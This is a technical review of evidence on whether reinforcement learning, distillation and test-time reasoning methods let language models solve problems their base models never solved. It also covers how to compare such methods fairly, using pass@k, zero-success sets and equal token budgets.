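The trained model soon solves the first problem and then gains nothing from further attempts. The base model needs more attempts to solve the first problem but eventually solves the second one too. Its curve passes the trained model's at k = 18.

The way training works makes such losses plausible. Yue and colleagues sampled eight solutions per question at each training step. If the model solves a question in 1% of attempts, all eight fail 92% of the time, so training seldom has a correct solution to reinforce. Updates from other questions change the same parameters and can make the rare solution even rarer. Training also makes a model's answers less varied. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below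 the base model's, so reduced randomness explains only part of the loss.

The pass@k curves of the base and trained models don't always cross. Yue and colleagues tried six training algorithms, and all six trained models had a pass@256 on MATH-500 slightly above the base model's 96.2%. The result also depends on what counts as a solution. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model stays ahead on AIME at every k when a solution needs sound reasoning as well as a correct answer.

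Training can make a model solve some new problems and fail others without changing its pass@k, so Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one block of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

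These lists are better evidence of sharpening than the curves, but they are a weak test for expansion. The base model left only seven AIME problems unsolved, and solving none of the seven is compatible with a true expansion rate as high as 35%. Testing for expansion requires a larger set of problems that the base model fails to solve.

### Expansion rates on MATH-Beyond

Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran that test on six trained models. Each model made 1,024 attempts at each MATH-Beyond problem that its base model had failed 1,024 times.

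| Base model | Trained model | Training | Problems solved | Expansion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 6 of 115 | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | Nemotron-Research-Reasoning 1.5B, version 1 | Reinforcement learning | 9 of 115 | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | Nemotron-Research-Reasoning 1.5B, version 2 | Reinforcement learning | 11 of 115 | 10% |
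| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | Skywork-OR1-7B | Reinforcement learning | 21 of 99 | 21% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 66 of 112 | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 77 of 116 | 66% |

Mayilvahanan and colleagues warn that the results for distillation, which seems to extend a model's range, and reinforcement learning, which seems barely to do so, are not directly comparable. The DeepSeek base models had already been distilled from R1, so their reinforcement learning began after the kind of training that gave the Qwen3 models their large gains. The Qwen3 base models had received no such training. They may also have had more false zeros, since models at that stage are sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Each pair was also tested on a different set of problems, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect that the Qwen3 training data resembled the problems used to test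 the Qwen3 models.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also did not correct the rates for luck. They treated the filter run as the baseline, which makes the baseline zero by construction, so they did not subtract a fresh one.

By a rough estimate, the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model would have solved about as many new problems with another 1,024 attempts as the models trained from it did. It had solved 66 of the 181 problems in the union set within 1,024 attempts, and each doubling of the attempts added about the same number. If that growth began with the first attempt, each of the ten doublings added about seven solutions. If it began only at 16 attempts, because the screening run had removed the easier problems, each of the six doublings added 11. Another 1,024 attempts would be one more doubling, so the unchanged model would probably have solved between seven and 11 of the 115 problems it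 had not yet solved. The three models trained from it solved six, nine and 11.

Luck could therefore account for all three of those results. The same calculation gives eight to 14 problems for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, compared with the 21 that Skywork-OR1-7B solved. For the Qwen3 base models it gives seven to 12, compared with 66 and 77. The true figures would be lower if the curves were already flattening at 1,024 attempts, and higher (about 20 problems for the smaller DeepSeek model) if the base models behaved like the unchanged Qwen3-8B in the frozen-model control on AIME.

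Skywork's gain looks real but modest. Its developers trained it at a higher temperature and controlled how varied its answers remained, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues take the gain as a sign that more exploration helps. That is only a guess, because only one of the models tested was trained this way, and it also differs from the others in size and training data.

### One model, one stream of problems

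Xu and colleagues removed most of the differences that make the MATH-Beyond results hard to compare. They trained one model, Qwen3-8B, in three rounds of 256 problems, and drew on the same problems for every version of the training.

For self-training, the model learned from its own solutions. In one version, the team kept solutions whose answers agreed with the majority of eight attempts, and in another, they kept solutions whose answers matched the answer key. For distillation, a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, generated the solutions, and the team kept those whose answers matched the key. Another version used the majority vote as the reward in reinforcement learning.

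Xu and colleagues tested the results on the 60 problems of AIME 2025 and 2026. They counted a problem as improved only if the trained model's 128 attempts beat the pooled baseline of 1,408 attempts in their exact test. The untrained model had solved 22 of the problems at most five times each in those 1,408 attempts. It had never solved ten of the 22.

| Training | Runs | Change in accuracy (points) | Improved, of the 22 | Improved, of the ten never solved |
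|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions, majority vote | 3 | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 2, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Own solutions, answer key | 1 | +1.8 | 2 | 1 |
| Majority vote as reward | 1 | +1.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Teacher's solutions, answer key | 3 | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 10, 11, 8 | 3, 4, 2 |

Distillation improved results on eight to 11 of the 22 problems in each run, and self-training on at most two. Because the distilled model might simply have improved at everything, Xu and colleagues used a regression to separate general improvement from any extra improvement on the 22. Distillation multiplied the odds of a correct answer on those problems by about seven beyond its general effect, while self-training on majority answers had no clear extra effect. The comparison probably understates the benefit of distillation, because the distilled model copied its teacher's long-winded style and hit the 8,192-token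 limit in 36% to 46% of its attempts.

The difference is much less certain for the ten problems that the untrained model never solved. With the runs pooled, distillation improved five of these problems and self-training improved two. A split at least that uneven would occur 35% of the time if the two methods were equally good. Xu and colleagues therefore claim only that distillation helps with rarely solved problems, not that it makes unsolved ones solvable.

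The results are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, because that version of the training made the model repeat itself endlessly. By the time of the test, 76% of its attempts hit the token limit. The self-training runs were also short, making about 270 updates to a small set of added parameters.

Self-training caused losses that don't show in average accuracy. Training a model on its own correct solutions raised its accuracy by 5.6 points on 1,163 problems, which were chosen because the model had been unreliable on many of them before training. But in the same run, 106 problems went from mostly solved to mostly unsolved. Repeated evaluations of an unchanged model produce about eight such changes.

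### Counting only finished failures

A trained model can also appear to solve new problems because it finishes its answers within the token limit and its base model doesn't. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) separated this effect from the others in 20 released reinforcement-learning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. All their base models already reasoned at length before answering. Each model made eight attempts per problem on two sets of physics problems and two sets of mathematics problems.

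Yang splits each change in pass@1 into three parts. Finishing is the change from giving an answer before the tokens run out, and reliability is the change from being right more often once finished. Reach, the part that could indicate new abilities, comes from problems on which the base model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong. Yang takes the trained model's score on those problems and subtracts the base model's score on problems on which the trained model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong.

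Suppose a test has 100 problems. The base model finishes every attempt at five of them but always fails, while the trained model succeeds half the time, which adds 2.5 points to the trained model's accuracy. The trained model finishes every attempt at three others but always fails, while the base model succeeds a quarter of the time, which subtracts 0.75 points. Net reach is 1.75 points.

Net reach was at most 2.1 points on all four sets of problems. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, where the base models often ran out of tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. On the problems where the trained models gained by finishing more often at 4,000 tokens, they were right in 68% of attempts, compared with 44% for their base models. With 64,000 tokens, the base models were right in 80% of attempts on these problems. At limits high enough for the base models to finish, most of the gain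 came from reliability.

Eight failed attempts are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time, so training that only makes existing solutions more frequent can appear to add new ones. Yang therefore examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. The base models made another 56 attempts at each of 121 of these problems and solved 87. Of the other 34, 22 no longer showed a difference when Yang ran both models again, and nine differed only in how the model had written its answer, which left three real differences. A reading of the remaining 23 problems, without more sampling, found two more. In total, only five of the 144 apparent new solutions (3.5%) were real.

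The small reach scores are fairly strong evidence that new solutions were rare, because the scores still include some sharpening that the filter didn't remove. But reach measures average accuracy, not coverage. If training raised the solve rate from zero to 10% on a tenth of the problems, reach would be only one point, even though ten attempts at each of those problems would solve about two-thirds of them. Yang's main physics set also contained only problems that another model had solved at least sometimes, which left less room for new solutions.

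The rule about finished attempts can also hide new abilities. If the base model fails a problem but leaves one of its eight attempts unfinished, the trained model's success counts as a gain in finishing or reliability. Such problems accounted for about a tenth of the gain where the base models usually finished, and about a third where they often ran out of tokens. In the second group, the base models with 64,000 tokens solved only 44% of the trained models' successes. Counting these problems as unsolved would raise net reach above two points for one model, ProRL v2, at 6.7.

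### Two cases where pass@k rises

Some training runs in 2026 did raise pass@k at large k. In the largest, Tang, Cao and colleagues (*Ring-Zero*, 2026) took a pretrained model with a trillion parameters and trained it by reinforcement learning, without first showing it any worked solutions. Its pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while its pass@1 kept climbing. After 3,600 steps, its single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 was 89%.

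Tang and colleagues interpret this as two phases. The model first starts using ways of reasoning that lay dormant after pretraining, and further training then makes it use them more reliably. This would reconcile the two sides of the dispute, since a comparison limited to later stages of training would show only sharpening.

Changes in the format and length of the model's reasoning could also explain the early rise. The base model rarely wrote out its reasoning, and training rewarded it for doing so in a fixed format. The token limit in training also grew from 4,000 to 64,000, doubling every 800 steps. A model that learns to reason at length will solve more problems within 1,024 attempts, even if a better prompt could have produced the same reasoning in the base model. Building the zero-success set with several prompts and a long token limit would help separate these explanations. Tang and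 colleagues don't think training can go beyond what pretraining provides, which they call a "rigid upper bound".

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* addresses problems from which a model learns nothing in ordinary training because every sampled solution fails. The team gave each of five models up to 256 attempts at a set of training problems. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 to 43 problems near the limit of what the model could solve, including some that had taken it dozens of attempts and some it had never solved. A teacher model wrote structured solutions to these problems. The team fine-tuned the model on the solutions, then trained it with ordinary reinforcement learning.

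On three mathematics tests, training with the teacher raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average, while reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by 0.5. The five base models together had 538 failures, counting a problem once for each model that never solved it in 256 attempts. After training, the models solved 226 of these (42%), but they had 38 new failures on problems that their base models had solved.

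This is the most favourable result for training on zero-success problems, but the model could apparently already solve some of those problems. Qwen3-8B solved only 12.2% of AIME 2025 within 256 attempts before training. In the control by Xu and colleagues, a model of the same name solved 35 of 60 problems (58%) from AIME 2025 and 2026 within 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning without a teacher raised the score from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly above the curriculum's 33.3%. A short token limit or an unsuitable prompt would explain both the low starting score and how easily training raised it.

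The paper's count of 86 unsolved problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is also inconsistent with the model's pass@256 scores, which imply about 53. Excluding that model, the trained models solved 173 of the 452 problems that the base models had failed to solve (38%). The base models would also have solved some of those 173 in a fresh run.

The results for Qwen2.5-7B are more convincing. On AIME 2025, its pass@256 was 26.7% both before training and after reinforcement learning alone, and 45.6% after the curriculum. The gain was about six problems, and it appeared only when the model had seen a teacher's solutions to other problems.

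Yang found no such transfer in a small experiment on physics. An 8-billion-parameter model received help with setting up hard problems, ranging from a hint in the prompt to a teacher's full derivation. In the four versions that Yang could evaluate, the model used the help during training but did no better on new problems than after plain reinforcement learning. When the model practised 60 hard problems repeatedly, its solve rate on them rose from 10% to 28%, but its solve rate on other hard problems didn't improve. The experiment is too small to overturn the curriculum result, since each kind of help was tested in only one run of at most 60 updates.

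### Whether longer training changes the answer

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProRL* that short training runs can't show what long ones do. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on varied reasoning tasks for much longer than was usual. They report that the trained model beat its base model across a wide range of k, including on tasks where the base model failed every attempt.

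The objection applies to much of the negative evidence. In the run where pass@256 fell, Yue and colleagues trained for 450 steps, and they left open whether a model trained for longer would eventually surpass the base model. Xu and colleagues stopped at about 270 updates and say their results apply only to that kind of training. ProRL v2, a later version of the model from Liu, Diao and colleagues, was trained for 3,000 steps, fifty times as many as in Yang's experiment.

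Other groups have tested the long-trained models, with mixed results. Two of them, both Nemotron models, were in the MATH-Beyond comparison. They solved nine and 11 of 115 problems, no more than a fresh run of their base model might have solved. But in Yang's study, ProRL v2 produced two of the five new solutions that survived checking, and its reach rose the most of any model's when unfinished problems counted as unsolved.

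Longer training alone doesn't seem to be enough to extend a model's reach. Among the 16 models in Yang's study whose developers state the number of steps, longer training was only weakly associated with reach (a rank correlation of 0.13, where 1 is a perfect match). The trillion-parameter model's pass@1024 also stopped rising while training continued. The variety of tasks may matter more. MATH-Beyond contains only competition mathematics, on which the DeepSeek base model was already strong, so it would not measure gains on other kinds of problem. Wu, Xuan and colleagues saw expansion on a different kind of problem, a graph-colouring puzzle.

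A fair test of the ProRL argument would follow one long training run. The experimenter would build zero-success sets for several kinds of task, pool many evaluations of the base model, and test saved copies of the trained model every few hundred steps. If new solutions kept appearing late in training at a rate above the pooled baseline, that would show the short runs had stopped too soon.

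## Comparing methods at equal token budgets

In most of the comparisons in the last section, a trained model and its base model had the same number of attempts. That is fair if the attempts are about equally long, but test-time methods often change their length. A method that reasons, summarises and reasons again can use as many tokens in one attempt as a plain model uses in dozens.

Suppose a model can try a problem with long attempts of 64,000 tokens or short ones of 8,000. Eight long attempts use 512,000 tokens, the same as 64 short ones. A pass@8 comparison therefore gives the long attempts eight times as much compute, 512,000 tokens against 64,000. The solve rates in this table are invented.

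| Problem | Attempt length | Solve rate | pass@8 | Chance of a solution with 512,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Long | 20% | 83% | 83% |
| Moderate | Short | 5% | 34% | 96% |
| Hard | Long | 2% | 15% | 15% |
| Hard | Short | 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |

On the moderate problem, long attempts have a much higher pass@8 than short ones but do worse when both get the same total number of tokens. On the hard problem, long attempts do better in both comparisons. For long attempts to do better at equal token budgets, one long attempt must be more likely to succeed than a set of eight short attempts is to include at least one success. If a short attempt has solve rate q, that probability is 1 − (1 − q)^8, which is 34% on the moderate problem and 0.8% on the hard one.

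An experimenter can also split the budget into attempts that are too short. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) averaged results for ten model configurations on 1,387 questions. With a limit of 128 tokens per attempt, pass@1 was 0.14%, and a second attempt raised the success rate only to 0.20%. Thousands of attempts this short would be a very weak baseline for one long attempt, so the short attempts need a length that works well on other problems.

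### Published comparisons that count tokens

*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) tested a way of varying a model's answers by splitting the same prompt into different tokens, which usually makes the prompt longer. On the HumanEval programming test, with the same number of prompt tokens for each method, ordinary random sampling did best, prompts with typing errors came second, and retokenized prompts came last. The comparison didn't count answer tokens, so it equalized only part of the compute.

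Multi-agent systems, in which several copies of a model work together, often lose their advantage too. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared a single model with five such systems, including debates and teams with assigned roles, using the same total number of reasoning tokens for each. With 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning, several of the multi-agent systems beat the single model. At larger budgets, the single model was either the best or statistically tied with the best. The token count excluded prompts, which favours the multi-agent systems because their members have to read one another's messages.

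Some methods keep their advantage after tokens are counted. *Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses a planner to write a different outline for each of k attempts and a second model to follow the outlines. On three years of AIME problems, a version with a trained planner matched the pass@64 of independent attempts with 67% less compute.

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k assumes independent attempts, so it doesn't apply when one plan coordinates them. If no two attempts succeed together, the chance of at least one success is kp, up to a maximum of 1. With p = 5% and ten attempts, that is 50%, versus 40% for independent attempts. With p = 0.05% and 64 attempts, it is 3.20% versus 3.15%. Avoiding repetition therefore adds almost nothing on a problem the model hardly ever solves. For a large gain on such a problem, the outlines would have to raise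 the solve rate of each attempt.

Small tests leave it unclear which method is better, even when tokens are counted carefully. In *Interaction Scaling* (2026), a program in which one model call proposes code and another reviews it solved 14 of 15 programming tasks with an average of 2,643 tokens. Longer reasoning solved 13 with 4,137 tokens, and a single ordinary attempt solved 11 with 1,406. In this run, the program with a reviewer used fewer tokens than longer reasoning but solved only one more task.

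### Counting attempts and interaction separately

An agent that uses tools has a second budget, the number of times it can act and read the result. Zhai and colleagues proposed a score in which both budgets vary. PASS@(k,T) is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts gives a correct answer when each attempt may use up to T rounds of interaction. They estimate it the same way as pass@k, using a separate batch of attempts for each T. When T is zero, the agent can't use its tool and the score is ordinary pass@k.

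The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a tool that searches ten paragraphs, two of which are relevant. The test set had 100 comparison questions, which need two unrelated facts, and 100 bridge questions, where the first search reveals what to look for next. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, the agent must first find out who the director is. The control was 100 mathematics problems with no tool.

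They compared the unchanged model with two trained versions. Both versions trained on the same 200 questions, one by imitating expert searches and the other by reinforcement learning. Each model made 64 attempts per question at each limit. These are the scores on bridge questions:

| Model | 64 attempts, no search | 64 attempts, one round | One attempt, five rounds | 64 attempts, five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
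| Unchanged | 3% | 67% | 36.3% | 77% |
| Imitation | 20% | 54% | 27.4% | 73% |
| Reinforcement learning | 9% | 71% | 33.5% | 81% |

A curve along one axis would have hidden these changes in the models' ranking. With five rounds, the unchanged model leads at one attempt and the reinforcement-learning model leads at 64. The imitation model has the highest coverage without search but the lowest once the agents can search.

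The unchanged model reached 67% coverage with 64 one-round attempts and 65% with 16 two-round attempts. The two-round attempts therefore achieved nearly the same coverage with at most half as many rounds in total. The 67% coverage with one round suggests that repeated sampling can often replace the second search on a bridge question, although Zhai and colleagues argue that it can't. The model may have known or guessed the missing fact.

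More rounds also lowered some scores. On comparison questions, the unchanged model's single-attempt score fell from 31.6% with two rounds to 18.6% with five. Each figure comes from 6,400 attempts, so chance can't explain the drop. In theory the score never falls as T grows, because an agent can leave extra rounds unused, but the two-round limit may have made the agent answer when it would otherwise have kept searching. The reinforcement-learning model's score fell only from 29.9% to 27.8%, so it trails the unchanged model at two rounds but leads by nine points at five.

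The evidence for new abilities is weaker than the pattern suggests. The reinforcement-learning model leads the unchanged one because it solved five bridge questions that the unchanged model missed and missed one that the unchanged model solved. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur 22% of the time. Against the imitation model the split was nine to one, which would occur about 2% of the time. Zhai and colleagues attribute that difference to the kind of training, since both models were trained on the same questions. But reinforcement learning took about 55 hours on one chip and imitation took 12 minutes, so the training compute also differed greatly.

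PASS@(k,T) doesn't equalize token counts either. Rounds vary in length, and in later rounds the model also has to read everything the earlier ones returned. To compare cells of the grid by compute, an experimenter has to record the tokens used in each.

### Any correct answer or the final one

Under coverage, a sequential method gets credit if any answer it produces along the way is correct. Rance and colleagues score their independent attempts the same way. The comparison is unfair when only one method gets this credit, as these invented scores show.

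| Method | Correct at any point | Correct when submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 60% | 45% |
| Independent attempts with a vote | 65% | 50% |

When both methods are scored the same way, the sequential method is five points behind on both measures. It appears ten points ahead only when its 60% on one measure is compared with the vote's 50% on the other. Scoring every intermediate answer also gives lucky guesses more chances to count.

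The same change to a method can raise coverage and lower final accuracy. Rance and colleagues ran recursive self-aggregation with a strong model and two weaker ones, choosing at random which model would write each answer. Coverage was highest when the strong model wrote about 83% of the answers. Final accuracy was highest when it wrote all of them, because the mixture of models replaced correct answers with wrong ones more often.

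### Coverage assumes a perfect verifier

Independent attempts have a similar gap between coverage and final accuracy. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) points out that this gap closes only if the verifier finds a correct answer whenever the attempts include one. An experimenter with an answer key has such a verifier, but someone with a new problem usually doesn't.

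*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that coverage for the older model Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 98% on a set of MATH problems, while a majority vote over its answers stayed near 43%. A vote converges on the model's most common answer, and *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) notes that if this answer is wrong, more attempts only make the wrong result more certain. On a problem with a 1% solve rate, the correct answer will win the vote only if the wrong answers are scattered very widely.

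A verifier that judges answers one at a time has a different limit, which Iyengar derives. Let p be the solve rate, t the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. An attempt produces an accepted answer with probability

s = tp + f(1 − p)

If the method makes N attempts and submits one of the accepted answers at random, it is right with probability

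(tp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

More attempts bring the second factor close to 1, but they don't change the first. Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. Accuracy then can't exceed 67% on a problem with a 10% solve rate, 15% at a 1% solve rate, or 1.8% at 0.1%. To reach 50% accuracy at a 0.1% solve rate, the verifier could accept only about one in 1,100 wrong answers. An ordinary verifier is therefore nearly useless on the problems in a zero-success set, even if a method's coverage on them is high.

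Asking several judges helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 fooled at least six of eight language-model judges.

Better coverage may therefore bring little practical benefit. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a larger model raised pass@16 by 2.80 percentage points on hard geometry problems. But when the same trained selector chose among the 16 answers, final accuracy rose by 0.58 points (95% interval −1.36 to 2.54).

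### What the token count leaves out

Many sequential methods generate text that never appears in an answer. If Self-Refine writes answers of 8,000 tokens and critiques of 2,000, a budget of 512,000 tokens allows 51 rounds, compared with 64 independent answers. Summaries and abandoned search branches also use tokens. Rance and colleagues matched their methods at 60 answers per problem, which didn't count the critiques and summaries, so they repeated the comparison using market prices and found similar effects on coverage.

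Hariri and colleagues argue that the budget should include the tokens used to choose an answer. If judging an answer once takes as many tokens as generating it, the budget for 64 unjudged attempts covers 32 attempts judged once each, or 16 judged three times each. Some selection methods compare every pair of answers, which means 2,016 pairs for 64 answers.

Hariri and colleagues also treat tokens as saved only if the method itself recognises a good answer and stops. If an experimenter lets the method finish and then uses the answer key to find the best stopping point, every token in the run still counts.

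Generating a token takes more computation when the context is long. In a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, each new token requires a calculation involving every token before it. Eight attempts of 64,000 tokens therefore need about eight times as many of these calculations as 64 attempts of 8,000, although the rest of the computation is about the same. Matching only the number of tokens favours the long attempts because it gives them more compute.

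Returning earlier text to the model also adds the cost of processing it again. A provider may charge less for text it has recently processed, but Rance and colleagues assumed no such discount, so they may have overstated the price of sequential methods.

Tokens from models of different sizes aren't equivalent either. Iyengar multiplies the token count by the number of parameters raised to a power. The exponent is 1 for computation, about 0.7 for typical prices, about 0.5 for waiting time and 0 for a flat price per token. A token from a model with 15 times as many parameters therefore counts as 15, 6.7, 3.9 or 1 tokens from the smaller model. If the ranking of two methods changes with the exponent, the experimenter has to say which measure matters.

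### Budgets that a method doesn't use

Two methods with the same budget may use different amounts of it. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.77 searches with a limit of 30 and 14.24 with a limit of 100, and its accuracy hardly changed. Plotting accuracy against the limit would suggest that more searching doesn't help, even though the agent barely searched more.

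In an extreme case from *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), an agent read the truncated beginning of a file, concluded that the file held 49 items when it held millions, and declared the task complete with nearly 4.95 million of its 5 million tokens unused. But 21 of the 60 runs ran out of tokens before the agent chose to stop.

When a method stops before using its full token budget, experimenters can plot results against the tokens it actually used, or use the remaining tokens for more runs. If a sequential method usually stops after 50,000 tokens, for example, a budget of 512,000 allows ten separate runs, and experimenters can measure their combined coverage. Changing the prompt sometimes helps too. Tran and Kiela found that Gemini models showed much less reasoning than their budget allowed, and that asking for more analysis before the answer often raised accuracy. The same request did not consistently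 help open models.

For attempts that run too long, *Continually self-improving AI* describes ending the reasoning at the token limit and prompting the model for its best answer so far. This avoids scoring an attempt as wrong merely because it was unfinished.

### Settings tuned for one side

The best temperature for one attempt may be a poor choice for a hundred. *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (2026) recounts that the best temperature for one version of Codex was about 0.2 at pass@1 and 0.8 at pass@100. The paper explains that this shift happens only when pass@k is averaged over a set of problems. For any single problem, pass@k rises with the solve rate, so the same temperature is best at every k. But a higher temperature may lower the solve rate on easy problems and raise it on hard ones, and the hard ones determine the average when k is large.

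An experimenter who tunes the new method but leaves the baseline at its default settings can report a gain where none exists. The remedy is to tune the baseline too, which is simple but tedious. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested its baseline, a model trained by reinforcement learning, at three temperatures. The baseline's pass@256 on 120 AIME problems was 58.25%, 61.40% and 59.10%. The proposed method scored 67.50%, 6.1 points above the baseline's best result. If the paper had tested the baseline only at the lowest temperature, the gain would have appeared to be 9.25 points.

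Uneven settings can favour a base model as well. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) used AIME 2025 to compare Qwen3-4B with a version of it trained by reinforcement learning. The base model scored lower at a single temperature but matched the trained model when its attempts were spread across many temperatures. The trained model ran only at temperature 1.4, the setting its developers had used. Sampling it across temperatures too might have restored its lead.

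Neither side of the comparison probably needs an elaborate mixture of temperatures. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) found that the best mixture gains little over a single temperature tuned for the number of attempts. That temperature should be tuned on other hard problems, because tuning it on the zero-success set would fit the method to the problems used to evaluate it.

### Curves that meet near the ceiling

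At large k, pass@k can hide differences in efficiency. Two methods with solve rates of 5% and 20% on every problem score 34% and 83% at pass@8, but both score essentially 100% at pass@256. The pass@256 scores don't show that the first method needs four times as many attempts per success.

A test can also be too easy to show a difference in coverage. Rance and colleagues set aside one experiment because its two baselines had already solved 395 and 389 of 400 problems, so even a perfect score would not have been a statistically significant improvement. Zero-success sets avoid this at first, but they also become too easy once methods solve most of their problems.

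The whole pass@k curve is more informative than any single point on it. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports pass@k at five values of k from 1 to 256, since training can raise one end of the curve and lower the other. When methods use attempts of different lengths, the horizontal axis should show total tokens instead of k.

### Baselines for a sound comparison

The experimenter should compare any test-time method with independent attempts by the same model that together use the same number of tokens. If the method uses 512,000 tokens per problem, the experimenter can run 64 attempts of 8,000 tokens and eight of 64,000, and use separate problems to choose between the two lengths. These attempts also serve as the fresh baseline, so they should come after the filter run.

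When a method mixes several models, the baseline should be the strongest of them. On 39 competition problems, Rance and colleagues found that 60 independent answers from their mixture covered 62.8%, while 60 from its strongest model covered 64.5%. Self-Refine with the mixture covered 65.0%, which is 2.2 points above the mixture baseline and 0.5 above the strongest-model baseline. They report both baselines, though the strongest model's answers also cost more.

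If the method uses a verifier, the baseline must use the same one. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (Yu, Di and colleagues, 2025) compares independent attempts with a sequential method that shows the model its own highest-scoring answers, using the same verifier and token budget for both. The sequential method did better across several tests, but it relies on a verifier that gives partial credit. If the verifier only marks answers right or wrong, no answer scores higher than the others until one has already solved the problem.

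A trained model often runs inside a scaffold, the program that decides what to ask the model and what to do with its answers. The unchanged model should then be tested with the same scaffold. Suppose a trained model with a scaffold solves 30 of 100 zero-success problems, while the unchanged model solves eight in independent attempts and 25 with the scaffold. Training then accounts for only five of the 22 additional problems solved.

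Finally, every method needs one score for coverage and another for the answers it submits, because a user without the answer key receives only the submitted answers.

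## What test-time methods have solved

Most of the evidence for test-time methods comes from ordinary tests, where sharpening alone can raise the score. Reasoning Cache is an exception, because Wu and colleagues also tested it on problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The method runs a loop while the model answers, and it also trains the model to use that loop. A success on those problems could therefore come from the loop, the training, or the extra tokens.

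### How Reasoning Cache works

The loop divides a long computation into turns. In the first turn, the model reasons about the problem for up to 16,000 tokens and gives an answer. It then receives a different instruction, to summarize the approaches it tried and its conclusions in at most 2,048 tokens. The program deletes the reasoning and starts the next turn with only the problem and the summary. At the end of each later turn, the model writes a new summary from its latest reasoning and the old summary. The output is the answer from the last turn. Sixteen turns allow 256,000 tokens of reasoning, but the model never works with more than about 20,000 at once.

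The short turns suit the base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which almost never reasons for more than 16,000 tokens at a stretch. Wu and colleagues forced it to continue by adding "Wait, let me continue thinking" whenever it stopped. Its accuracy on the HMMT competition rose only from 39.8% to 46.7%, and its answer rarely changed after the first few additions. Twelve turns of the loop raised accuracy to 56.7% without training.

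A good summary may help the way a hint does. Qu and colleagues found that showing the model a short opening from a human solution can make it much more likely to solve a problem it usually fails. But in the loop, the model has to write the hint itself. In the next turn, it most often checks claims in the summary and sometimes tries a different approach.

Summaries can also pass on mistakes. In one geometry problem that Wu and colleagues print, the model has to find the side of a square that fits along a segment of length 1. The correct answer is √3 − 1. In an earlier turn, the model had put one corner of the square in the wrong place, found no valid figure, and guessed √2, which is longer than the segment. The summary contained the wrong coordinates and the guess. In the next turn, the model worked out the corner again and made the same mistake.

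### Training a model to use its summaries

To train the model, the program runs three turns of the loop on a problem and picks two of the three summaries at random. The model then makes eight new attempts from each summary, and reinforcement learning rewards the correct ones. Wu and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for writing summaries that led to correct answers, but this made training less effective. They suspect that good summaries often went unrewarded because the problem was too hard to finish in one more turn.

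Training runs three turns at a time, far fewer than the 16 used in testing. In the second stage of training, the program therefore saves its summaries and resumes from them when it next reaches the same problem, so each pass through the data can add three turns to the chain. No single stretch of reasoning exceeds 16,000 tokens.

With 192,000 tokens per run, the trained model, RCT-4B, scored 66.3% on HMMT. With the same loop, a version trained by ordinary reinforcement learning scored 60.2%, and the untrained model scored 56.7%. The loop alone therefore accounts for 17 of the 26.5 points gained over a single attempt.

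The untrained model matched RCT-4B's score of 66.3% with another test-time method, recursive self-aggregation, in which the model writes new answers from a pool of old ones. That took about 80 answers, or up to 1.3 million tokens, nearly seven times the budget of RCT-4B's run. But training raised the score with this method too. RCT-4B reached 70.2% with recursive self-aggregation, and 75.4% when it wrote each answer with eight turns of the loop, which takes up to eight times as many tokens.

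### The result on never-solved problems

These HMMT scores are all averages, so Wu and colleagues also tested the models on their zero-success set of Omni-MATH problems. Each model used the loop in 16 runs per problem, with 256,000 tokens per run. The untrained model had a pass@16 of 20%, and the trained model nearly 35%. They conclude that the loop lets models solve difficult problems that "cannot be solved by scaling parallel compute".

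The loop used sixteen runs of 256,000 tokens, or about 4.1 million tokens per problem, the same budget as 256 independent attempts of 16,000 tokens. The loop solved 20% or 35% of the problems. The independent attempts solved none, because Wu and colleagues had removed every problem that those attempts solved. A fair comparison needs 256 fresh attempts by the unchanged model, which Wu and colleagues do not report.

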